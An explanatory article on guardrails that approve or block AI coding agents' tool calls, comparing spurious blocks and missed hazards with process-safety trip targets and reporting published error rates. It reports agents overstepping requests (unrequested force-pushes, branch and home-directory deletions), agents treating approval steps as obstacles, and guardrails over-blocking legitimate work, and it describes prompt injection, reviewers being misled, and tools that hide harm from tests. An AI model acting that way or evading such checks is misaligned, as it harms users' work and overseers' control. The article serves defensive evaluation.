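# Balancing spurious blocks against missed hazards in guardrails for AI agent actions

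## Two ways a protective layer can fail

An action guardrail is a layer of software that inspects what an AI agent is about to do and then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. It can fail by blocking harmless work that the user wanted or by letting a harmful action through. Making a guardrail stricter usually lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more harmless ones, so its operator has to decide how much of each error to accept. Process-safety engineers, who protect refineries, pipelines and chemical plants, have faced the same decision for more than twenty years, and their sector's standard requires them to set a separate numerical limit on each kind of failure.

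### Agents, tool calls and guardrails

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by operating other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among an agent's tools, and uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as run a command, fetch a page or delete a file. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. An action guardrail sits between the tool call and its execution.

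A guardrail for agent actions differs from the filters that screen a chatbot's language. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes content safety, which means preventing harmful text, from execution safety, which means preventing unauthorised tool calls. An agent can delete the wrong database without writing anything offensive. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify another model's inputs and outputs, addresses content safety. Research on execution safety includes *ToolSafe* (2026), which trains a model to check each tool call before it runs.

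Coding agents provide the clearest examples. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's own machine. By default, it used to ask the developer to approve commands and file changes. In its "auto mode", a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to approve them instead. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 2026. In one case inside the company, the classifier correctly stopped an attempt to grant someone full administrative control of a cloud account when the request was for read-only access to billing.

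Suppose a developer asks the agent to push (upload) code to another of their company's repositories. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote locations already configured for the current repository, so it treats the company's other repositories as external and blocks a legitimate push. Anthropic's documentation lists pushes to one's own repositories among the most common false positives. Adding the company's account to the list of trusted places fixes the problem.

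Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite error, a missed hazard. A user says "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes awaiting review), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the shared server and can destroy other people's work. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the user's request as consent, although the user never mentioned force-pushing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

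The blocked push is a *spurious block*, the blocking of a harmless, authorised action. The force-push is a *missed hazard*, a harmful or unauthorised action that the guardrail lets through. The spurious-block probability, *f*, is the share of harmless, authorised actions that the guardrail blocks, and papers usually call it the false positive rate. The miss probability, *m*, is the share of hazardous actions that it lets through, or the false negative rate. The two shares have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. A guardrail can score perfectly on one measure and still be useless. Blocking nothing gives *f* = 0 but *m* = 1, and blocking everything gives *m* = 0 but *f* = 1.

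### The same pair of failures in a plant

In an industrial plant, the counterpart of an action guardrail is the safety instrumented function (SIF). It consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, such as a valve, which together bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses a layout similar to a gas line, in which one part of the equipment can withstand 139 bar and another only 48. Three transmitters measure the pressure. If at least two of them read 48 bar or more, the logic unit signals two shutdown valves to close, and either valve is enough to stop the flow.

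A *demand* is an event or condition that requires the function to act, in this case the pressure reaching 48 bar. The *safe state* is the condition in which the danger is under control, with the valves shut and the flow stopped. A *spurious trip* occurs when the function acts without a demand, as when the valves close at normal pressure. A *dangerous failure* leaves the function unable to act when a demand occurs. It may go unnoticed for months, because a valve stuck open looks much like one that is meant to be open.

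In *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Vatn gives a safety system two main functions: to act when a demand occurs, and not to act when none has. Ye insists that engineers analyse these separately, even for the same hardware. Installing two shutdown valves one after the other makes it more likely that at least one will close in an emergency, but also that one will close for no reason and stop production. A figure for how well the pair handles emergencies therefore does not show how often it will interrupt normal work.

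### Why the standard limits spurious trips

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a target for each kind of failure. The first is an integrity target. For safety instrumented functions (SIFs) that act only rarely, it is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the function does not act when a demand occurs. The second, as Ye reports, is the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF". The spurious trip rate (STR) is the number of trips per unit of time with no demand present. Both targets belong in the written safety requirements, which engineers draw up before they design the system, along with details such as how operators reset the function after a shutdown and how they clear a bypass.

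Ye gives three reasons for limiting spurious trips, and two of them concern safety, even though these trips leave the plant in its safe state. The more general standard IEC 61508 classes the faults that cause them as "safe failures".

Ye's first reason is that operators stop trusting a function that repeatedly trips without cause, and they may bypass it, disabling it temporarily or permanently. A bypassed function gives no protection, however low its calculated probability of failure on demand. The second reason is that people must investigate every trip, reset the system and restart the process, and at each step they could make a mistake that they would have had no chance to make if the plant had kept running. The last reason, and the only economic one, is that an unnecessary shutdown loses production.

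Ye states these reasons as an engineering consultant and gives no incident figures to support them. Lundteigen and Rausand give a very similar list in their teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, and add that stopping and starting puts excessive stress on equipment. They also question whether a spurious activation is always safe in itself. An airbag that inflates during normal driving creates a hazard, and so can a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that splits the stream from an oil well into its parts.

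All three reasons have counterparts in a developer's work. A user who loses patience with an action guardrail can turn it off. Someone has to read each blocked action, work out why the guardrail blocked it and restart the task, perhaps hastily. Meanwhile, the work is delayed. Both fields now have a fair amount of data on how often people switch such protection off.

Ye observes that engineers often neglect the spurious target despite the requirement. They focus on the probability of failure on demand, which determines the grade of safety integrity a function can claim. Spurious trips are tied to "safe" failures and have no such grade. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 also provide no formula for the spurious trip rate. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise note that IEC 61511 requires engineers to estimate the rate and consider it in their design, but gives no guidance on how. Ye even found a wrong formula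 for one common sensor arrangement in a technical report by the automation society ISA, which the oil company Saudi Aramco used as the source of its own formulas. The process industry's example therefore has a weakness, since requiring two numbers does not guarantee that people will work equally hard on both.

### How far the comparison carries

Most of the plant vocabulary has a direct equivalent for agents.

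| In a plant | For an action guardrail |
|---|---|
| Demand: the pressure reaches its limit | The agent proposes a hazardous action |
| Demand rate: demands per year | Hazard share (*h*): the fraction of all proposed actions that are hazardous |
| Safety instrumented function: sensor, logic, valve | The guardrail's view of the action, the rules or model that judge it, and the code that stops it |
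| Safe state: the flow stops | The action does not run |
| Spurious trip | Spurious block |
| Dangerous failure on demand | Missed hazard |
| Spurious trip rate (STR), per hour | Spurious-block probability (*f*), per harmless action |
| Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Miss probability (*m*) |
| Bypass: operators disable the function | Users switch the guardrail off or exempt actions from it |
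| Proof test: technicians create a demand on purpose | Testers submit hazardous actions on purpose |

The mathematics carries over less well, because most plant formulas describe hardware that breaks at random as time passes. Take a single valve that develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per hour, and suppose that technicians test it every τ hours and leave it as good as new. The probability that it has failed by *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives Vatn's standard result:

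PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With one hidden fault per million hours and one test a year (8,760 hours), the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0044, or roughly one failure in every 230 demands. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD, because a fault would stay hidden for half as long on average.

A classifier does not wear out like this. If it misses 5% of a set of hazardous actions, it does so from the day it is installed, and weekly testing won't change that rate unless somebody changes the model, its instructions or the information it receives. The fault lies in how the classifier judges particular inputs. Vatn points out that the PFD is the probability that a system is unable to act at a given time, whether or not a demand arrives. A stuck valve is stuck for every surge of pressure, but a guardrail may block a mass deletion and allow a force-push a minute later without anything having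 broken. Its miss probability therefore applies to a particular set of hazardous actions and may be very different for another set.

Process engineers call failures of this sort systematic failures, which are faults of design or procedure that go away only when someone changes the design or procedure. According to Vatn, IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures, while the PDS method, developed by the Norwegian research group SINTEF, adds a separate "test-independent" term for systematic ones. A guardrail's *m* is much more like that term than like λτ/2.

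Spurious trips have a similar complication. Lundteigen and Rausand build up the trip rate of each part of a safety function from three contributions:

STR = STR(internal failures) + STR(false demands) + STR(detected dangerous faults)

Ye's formulas cover device faults but not false demands, which are the closest equivalent to a guardrail blocking a harmless push. For example, reflected sunlight can set off a flame detector, and so can a welding torch, whose flame is real but isn't an emergency. The detector can be working properly in both cases. False demands are one of several causes of spurious trips in a plant, but they account for most of a guardrail's spurious blocks.

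It can also be harder to tell what counts as a demand on a guardrail. We can measure whether the pressure has reached 48 bar, but whether an agent's action is hazardous may depend on what the user meant, who owns a file or who can read a repository. Anthropic notes that the same push can be routine or a leak of confidential code depending on its destination. Two careful people could disagree about whether "clean up" covered a particular deletion, and therefore about whether the guardrail had failed and in which direction.

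The largest difference from a plant is that an attacker can deliberately search for gaps in an agent's guardrail. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Overeagerness and honest mistakes are loosely comparable to upsets in a plant, since nobody chooses them in order to defeat the guardrail. An attacker who uses prompt injection can try one wording after another until something passes, so a miss probability measured on ordinary mistakes does not predict performance under attack. Anthropic also warns that the miss rate from its tests with synthetic attacks is not the rate on real traffic, so the inference fails in the other direction too.

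### The trouble with the word "guardrail"

The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced a study called *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, asked whether the common talk of guardrails is too simplistic. It proposed using safety engineering to find more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI.

The image of a roadside guardrail leaves out spurious blocks, because a fixed steel barrier makes no judgements and never blocks a driver who is staying in lane. It also suggests a continuous barrier, whereas an action guardrail is a fallible check that some hazardous actions will get past. In process safety, a protection layer is any independent mechanism, such as a relief valve or an emergency plan, that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. Engineers expect each layer to fail some of the time, and they ask how often it fails and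 what backup exists when it does.

Later work on AI has moved in the same direction, often keeping the word. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that industrial practice has converged on layered defence, which combines checks on inputs and outputs, validation of agents' actions and continuous testing with simulated attacks. It adds that guardrails "rarely guarantee safety", since most rely on heuristics and lack any formal proof of what they cover. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that run-time filtering usually cannot make an agent safe if the agent has broad access to tools and a poorly defined job. Some of the protection has to come from other measures, such as isolating the agent's network or giving it fewer permissions. For example, an agent without credentials for the production database cannot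 delete it, even if a classifier fails to block the attempt.

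## How an action guardrail reaches a decision

A developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", the parallel versions of the code that a team creates while working on changes. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and writes a command to delete those whose names match a pattern, although the developer may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic adapted this case from its internal incident log. Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are deployed guardrails that would handle the command differently.

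### Auto mode

Auto mode applies fixed rules before any model judges the command. A built-in allowlist passes tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule would prevent the classifier from receiving the commands that can do the most damage. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the developer can review them later through version control. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the exceptions are edits to sensitive files, such as Git's own records and shell startup scripts, which go to the classifier.

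These exemptions remove delay and spurious blocks from much of an agent's work, but the classifier then cannot catch a harmful edit to an ordinary project file.

Neither exemption covers the branch deletion, which is a shell command that changes a remote server, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch in March 2026 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Its instructions consist of a fixed template and three lists that users can edit: the places to trust, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. Under the template, the classifier should judge a command by what it would do, whatever its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents.

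The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". Any action it passes runs at once. If it flags an action, the same model receives the same input again, with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage adds little computation to process the input, because the system can reuse most of the work from the first. According to Anthropic, auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the reason and can look for another way to do the job.

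The guardrail blocks an action only if both the fast filter and the reasoning stage flag it. Adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter can therefore only lower the spurious-block probability (*f*) and raise the miss probability (*m*).

A separate probe scans tool results, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads them. If a result seems to contain a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning but does not block anything. To succeed, an attacker has to steer the agent despite any warning and make it propose an action that the classifier accepts as part of the user's request.

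### Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. Deleting branches on a server requires the network, so the agent would have to ask permission to run that command outside the sandbox. The request would normally go to the developer, but with Auto-review switched on, it goes to a second Codex agent.

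*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI gives this decision to a separate agent. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle to get around. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, so a better reviewer can reduce both missed hazards and spurious blocks.

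Suppose the agent deletes a folder of unsaved work inside the project. In Codex this is a local command within the sandbox, so it runs without review. In Claude Code the shell command goes to the classifier, whose default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. However, a sandbox enforces its limits mechanically, and the agent cannot change them by argument. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of cases in which Codex had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, the user had given it full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review, and the agent had deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. A sandbox that limits changes to the project folder would normally prevent that.

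The two systems also differ in who uses them. Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode. Codex users choose Auto-review through a setting or, since August 2026, a command-line option described in Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

### The published error rates

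In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions. The harmless set was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. For the first hazardous set, Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeagerness, in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. For the second, it generated 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data to an outside destination, known as exfiltration.

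| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | *f* | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | *m* | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltrations | *m* | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the real calls were harmless, the fast filter flagged about 850 harmless calls and the reasoning stage released about 810 of them. The reasoning stage also released some hazardous actions, which more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, to 17%. That figure is based on only about nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic nevertheless calls it "the honest number" because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. Overeager actions are harder to recognise than exfiltration because they look like ordinary problem-solving taken a step too far.

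In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the use of Auto-review inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

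Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved requests from March 2026. For hazardous actions, the team reports recall, which is 1 − *m*. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeagerness and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection set, recall fell to 90.2%. The team says the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed.

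Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overeagerness is not directly comparable to auto mode's 17%, because the two test sets have little in common. OpenAI wrote its cases, whereas Anthropic collected real ones that had already caused trouble. Auto-review's recall also covers only actions that reach the reviewer. A harmful deletion inside the sandbox does not reach the reviewer, so it is not counted as a miss even though the user loses the files.

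The figures for harmless work are no easier to compare. An approval rate of 99.1% implies that Auto-review denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. That equals *f* only if all those requests were harmless, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand. The denominator matters even more, because seven denials are about 1% of the 720 reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all 10,000. OpenAI uses the larger denominator to report an "effective" approval rate of 99.93%. Anthropic does not specify whether its 10,000 calls include those that its fixed rules would have allowed without the classifier, so its 0.4% could correspond to either of OpenAI's figures.

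OpenAI reports a third safety result, 96.1% recall on a benchmark called MonitoringBench. Unlike the first two results, this one is measured over whole sequences of actions. The reviewer succeeds if it rejects any action in a sequence, so it may have several chances to catch one attack.

Later results do not settle the comparison. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands written for a study, a miss rate of 11%. It also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, against auto mode and OpenAI's Codex with Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

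These percentages mostly reflect how well the agents themselves resist attack. Without a guardrail, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The rate was 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and adding Auto-review removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.

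### What the classifier reads

Designers can change both of a guardrail's error rates by altering the information it receives, even if its rules stay the same. Auto mode's classifier, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose and all tool results.

The agent's prose could mislead the classifier. An agent might write that a deletion is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might accept that claim. Tool results are dangerous because they are the main route for prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, so the attacker's words cannot influence it. It doesn't need the file either, since sending passwords to an outside address goes against what the user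 asked for, whatever prompted the agent.

Because of this choice, if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

Anthropic tested two alternatives. When it restored the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeagerness set. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its action favourably. When it removed the user's messages as well, leaving only tool calls, the miss rate was the lowest of all, but the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it could recognise a dangerous command but had no evidence that the user wanted it. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant.

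OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, but rarely does. With this information, a reviewer could find out where the job number came from, but it could also read a hostile web page or a persuasive excuse. Trębacz and colleagues found during testing that attackers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving a command, but they do not say whether the extra information was responsible.

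Neither reviewer receives the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model concealing its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, so they recommend monitoring its reasoning separately. For its Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced additional classifiers that check both reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

According to Anthropic, the requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier now leave out read-only lookups and include CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. A line in that file such as "never force push" therefore guides both the agent and the classifier. But the file is often stored in the project's repository, so it is one way a repository's contents can still reach the classifier. The classifier does ignore any settings in the project folder that define what auto mode trusts, because otherwise a downloaded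 repository could supply its own exceptions.

Delegation creates a similar problem. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task that no user requested would look fully authorised. To prevent this, the classifier also checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison.

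### Danger and consent

The classifier can usually recognise danger from the command alone. The user's consent is harder to judge, because it depends on what they wrote, perhaps an hour earlier and in general terms. This helps explain why most of the misses Anthropic examined resembled the unrequested force-push.

Anthropic's instructions for auto mode are already strict. They tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. In the misses, the classifier found something that resembled approval, such as the user's agreement to a similar action earlier in the session, and did not check whether it covered everything the new action would do. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

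The current rules require more specific consent. According to Anthropic, an action stays blocked if the user only writes "you can force-push", because the user has to name what makes the action dangerous, in this case the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some rules, including the built-in one against exfiltration, allow no approval. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but the classifier has to find it in the transcript each time, so the prohibition can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation.

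Rules like these let the classifier compare the user's words with the details of the command, which should reduce misses. They also require users to be more specific, because the classifier will block an action that a developer meant to allow but permitted only in general terms. Anthropic's later tests use different sets of actions, so they do not show whether the 17% has fallen.

Many tests of guardrails cannot measure this kind of judgement. If every force-push in a test is forbidden and every routine command is allowed, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising force-pushes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark designed to remove that shortcut. Each of its 50 scenarios describes one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The operation is identical down to the amount and the recipient, but the evidence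 shows valid permission in only two of the contexts. For example, an employee may have the authority to issue the refund in one context and have lost it in another. A guardrail that always allows or always blocks gets half of the contexts wrong.

Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186 of them. The team then tested eight guardrail configurations on 40 of the scenarios, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. Two configurations made no errors: the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that applies a policy written by its operator. Three others each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden requests and denied 8 to 15 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content rather than permission, made no spurious blocks but allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, a miss rate of 90%.

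A perfect score on these scenarios did not guarantee accurate decisions elsewhere. The team also used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that apply access rules written as code and so supply the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and denied ten of the 767 lawful ones. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly approved 12 and denied 174 lawful requests, a spurious-block rate of about 23%. In one case it refused to show a user called Diana an expense claim that she had submitted herself. The rules gave her access only through a chain of roles, in which a submitter counted as an editor and an editor counted as a viewer.

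The study also found that a guardrail can appear cautious when the system is simply unable to read its decisions. Jing and colleagues asked the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B to give its findings and evidence in a structured format along with its decision. The model often got the format wrong, and the system blocked any request for which it could not read a decision. In one run, the guardrail stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable answers and only 22 from real denials. Only ten of the 80 lawful requests were completed. When the researchers forced the output into the correct format without changing the instructions, the guardrail still stopped every forbidden request, and 71 of the lawful ones were completed.

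Deployed guardrails can fail in the same way. Claude Code, for example, blocks an action when it cannot read the classifier's answer, although it tells the agent that no judgement took place. Calculating *m* from the number of blocked hazards would credit the classifier with blocks that happened only because its answer was unreadable. Relaxing the classifier's rules would not address the cause of the spurious blocks that result from these failures.

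AuthorizationPairs is still easier than a developer's session in one respect, because it gives the guardrail a written policy and explicit evidence of who may do what, whereas auto mode may have only a phrase like "clean up the PR" to interpret. The benchmark also tests single decisions rather than long tasks, and the researchers did not include auto mode or Auto-review in their tests.

### Evidence about what a command will do

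Some errors occur because the guardrail lacks facts about the files and servers that a command will affect. For example, `git reset --hard` is harmless if all changes in the project are already committed and destructive if they are not. A classifier given only the command cannot distinguish the two cases, and a stricter or looser threshold only trades missed hazards for spurious blocks or the reverse.

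Auto mode now supplies some of these facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether any such work exists. This does not reopen the prompt injection route that Anthropic closed by removing tool results, because the guardrail, not the agent, chooses the check. A rule about deletions also helps the classifier get missing facts. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier cannot determine the variable's value, it blocks the command. The agent can then try again with the full path written out, so a spurious block adds one retry but gives the classifier the information it lacked.

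Anthropic also gave the classifier information about whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. How well this works depends on what reaches the classifier. According to the documentation, for requests that Claude Code sends itself, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address, its name or something in the readable part of the conversation suggests otherwise. If the agent looks up the repository's status, the classifier doesn't see the answer, because it never receives tool results. After Anthropic added this information, along with the Git checks and new rules on handling data, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a spurious-block rate for the same change, so it is unclear whether the extra evidence reduced both errors or the new rules made the classifier stricter.

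In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Their example is `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete a project's old build files and compile it again. What it deletes depends on a file called the Makefile, and might be a folder of temporary files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. A guardrail that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases because the text is the same.

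The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network disabled. It records what the command does at the operating-system level and condenses the record into a report, typically under a kilobyte, that lists file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. A language model compares these effects with the user's task. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and returns the reason to the agent.

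To measure both spurious blocks and missed hazards, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a tool that does no damage, so any block of a twin is spurious. They then varied what the approving model received.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
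|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the approver the full dialogue reduced harm but increased spurious blocks, much as a stricter threshold would. Asking a model to predict the effects from the code reduced harm further, but the approver kept blocking harmless tools. Only showing it the observed effects reduced both harm and spurious blocks. The approver did best without any dialogue, probably because no user in these tasks had asked for the hidden damage. If the user might have wanted the files deleted, the approver would also need to see what the user said.

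Auto mode did badly on the same tasks, blocking the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 3.9% of the twins, so it could not tell them apart. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and auto mode allowed a command that also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its approver blocked the command. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so these are not results for the version Anthropic ships. But Caper's approver used the same model, and when they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

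The researchers designed those tasks to hide the harm from anyone reading the command, which favours Caper. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no guardrail, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper blocked nearly a quarter of all commands, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, compared with 57.4% with no guardrail. SABER has no safe twins, so it can't be used to measure how many of those blocks were spurious.

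More evidence does not make up for a poor judge either. When Wu and colleagues gave the effects report to a weaker model, its spurious blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command and a second and a half to each blocked one, on top of roughly three seconds for the model's decision. More seriously, it can reverse only what happens inside the container. It could not test the branch deletion by running it, because the branches are on another machine and restoring the snapshot would not bring them back. With the network disabled, the test would show only that the command had tried to reach the server. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the test environment and does no harm there, or one that delays the damage until later. Neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

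## Turning error rates into two numerical targets

A team that runs coding agents wants to know how often the guardrail will interrupt harmless work and how often it will let a harmful action through. To calculate these two counts from the spurious-block probability (*f*) and the miss probability (*m*), the team also needs the number of actions and the hazard share (*h*). It can then compare each count with the most it will tolerate.

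### From rates to counts

Suppose agents propose *N* actions. Then *Nh* of them are hazardous and *N*(1 − *h*) are harmless, which gives:

Spurious blocks = N(1 − h)f

Missed hazards = Nhm

The guardrail also correctly blocks *Nh*(1 − *m*) hazardous actions. Dividing these by all the blocks gives the share of blocks that are correct, which statisticians call precision. *N* cancels out:

Share of blocks that are correct = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

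If one in a thousand actions is hazardous (*h* = 0.1%), then 10,000 actions include 10 hazardous and 9,990 harmless ones. The error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode give the following counts.

| | Both stages (*f* 0.4%, *m* 17%) | Fast filter alone (*f* 8.5%, *m* 6.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious blocks | 40 | 849 |
| Missed hazards | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Hazards correctly blocked | 8.3 | 9.3 |
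| Share of blocks that are correct | 17% | 1% |

With both stages, the classifier correctly allows 99.6% of harmless actions, yet about five out of six blocks are spurious. Harmless actions outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, so even a 0.4% error rate on harmless actions produces more spurious blocks than there are hazards (the base-rate effect). Catching all ten hazards would raise the share of correct blocks only to 20%. At the current detection rate, *f* would have to fall to about 0.08%, a fifth of its present value, for half of the blocks to be correct.

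The result depends heavily on *h*. With the same two error rates, 68% of blocks would be correct if 1% of actions were hazardous, but only 2% would be if 0.01% were. The same guardrail therefore looks worse to its users when the agent takes fewer hazardous actions.

The 0.1% is an assumption, but OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions suggests it is about right. Auto-review denied seven of them. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of the hazards it received, about eight hazardous actions reached it, or 0.08% of the total. Harmful actions inside the sandbox would add to that figure.

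Many tests use a far higher hazard share. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode in 128 deliberately varied scenarios, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. A Claude model labelled the agent's 253 actions, with some human checking. By those labels, 142 of the actions were hazardous, and auto mode missed 115 of them (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Both rates are much worse than Anthropic's, yet 55% of the blocks were correct, because more than half of the actions were hazardous. With the same two rates and a hazard share of 0.1%, about one block in a thousand would be correct.

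### Per action, per session or per hour

An error rate also needs a stated denominator. The table above assumes the 0.4% applies to all 10,000 actions, but it may apply only to those that reach the classifier. Suppose only 720 actions go to a reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and all ten hazards are among them. Then 0.4% of the 710 harmless actions is about three spurious blocks instead of 40, and roughly three-quarters of all blocks are correct instead of 17%. The calculation is valid only if *f*, *m* and *h* use the same denominator.

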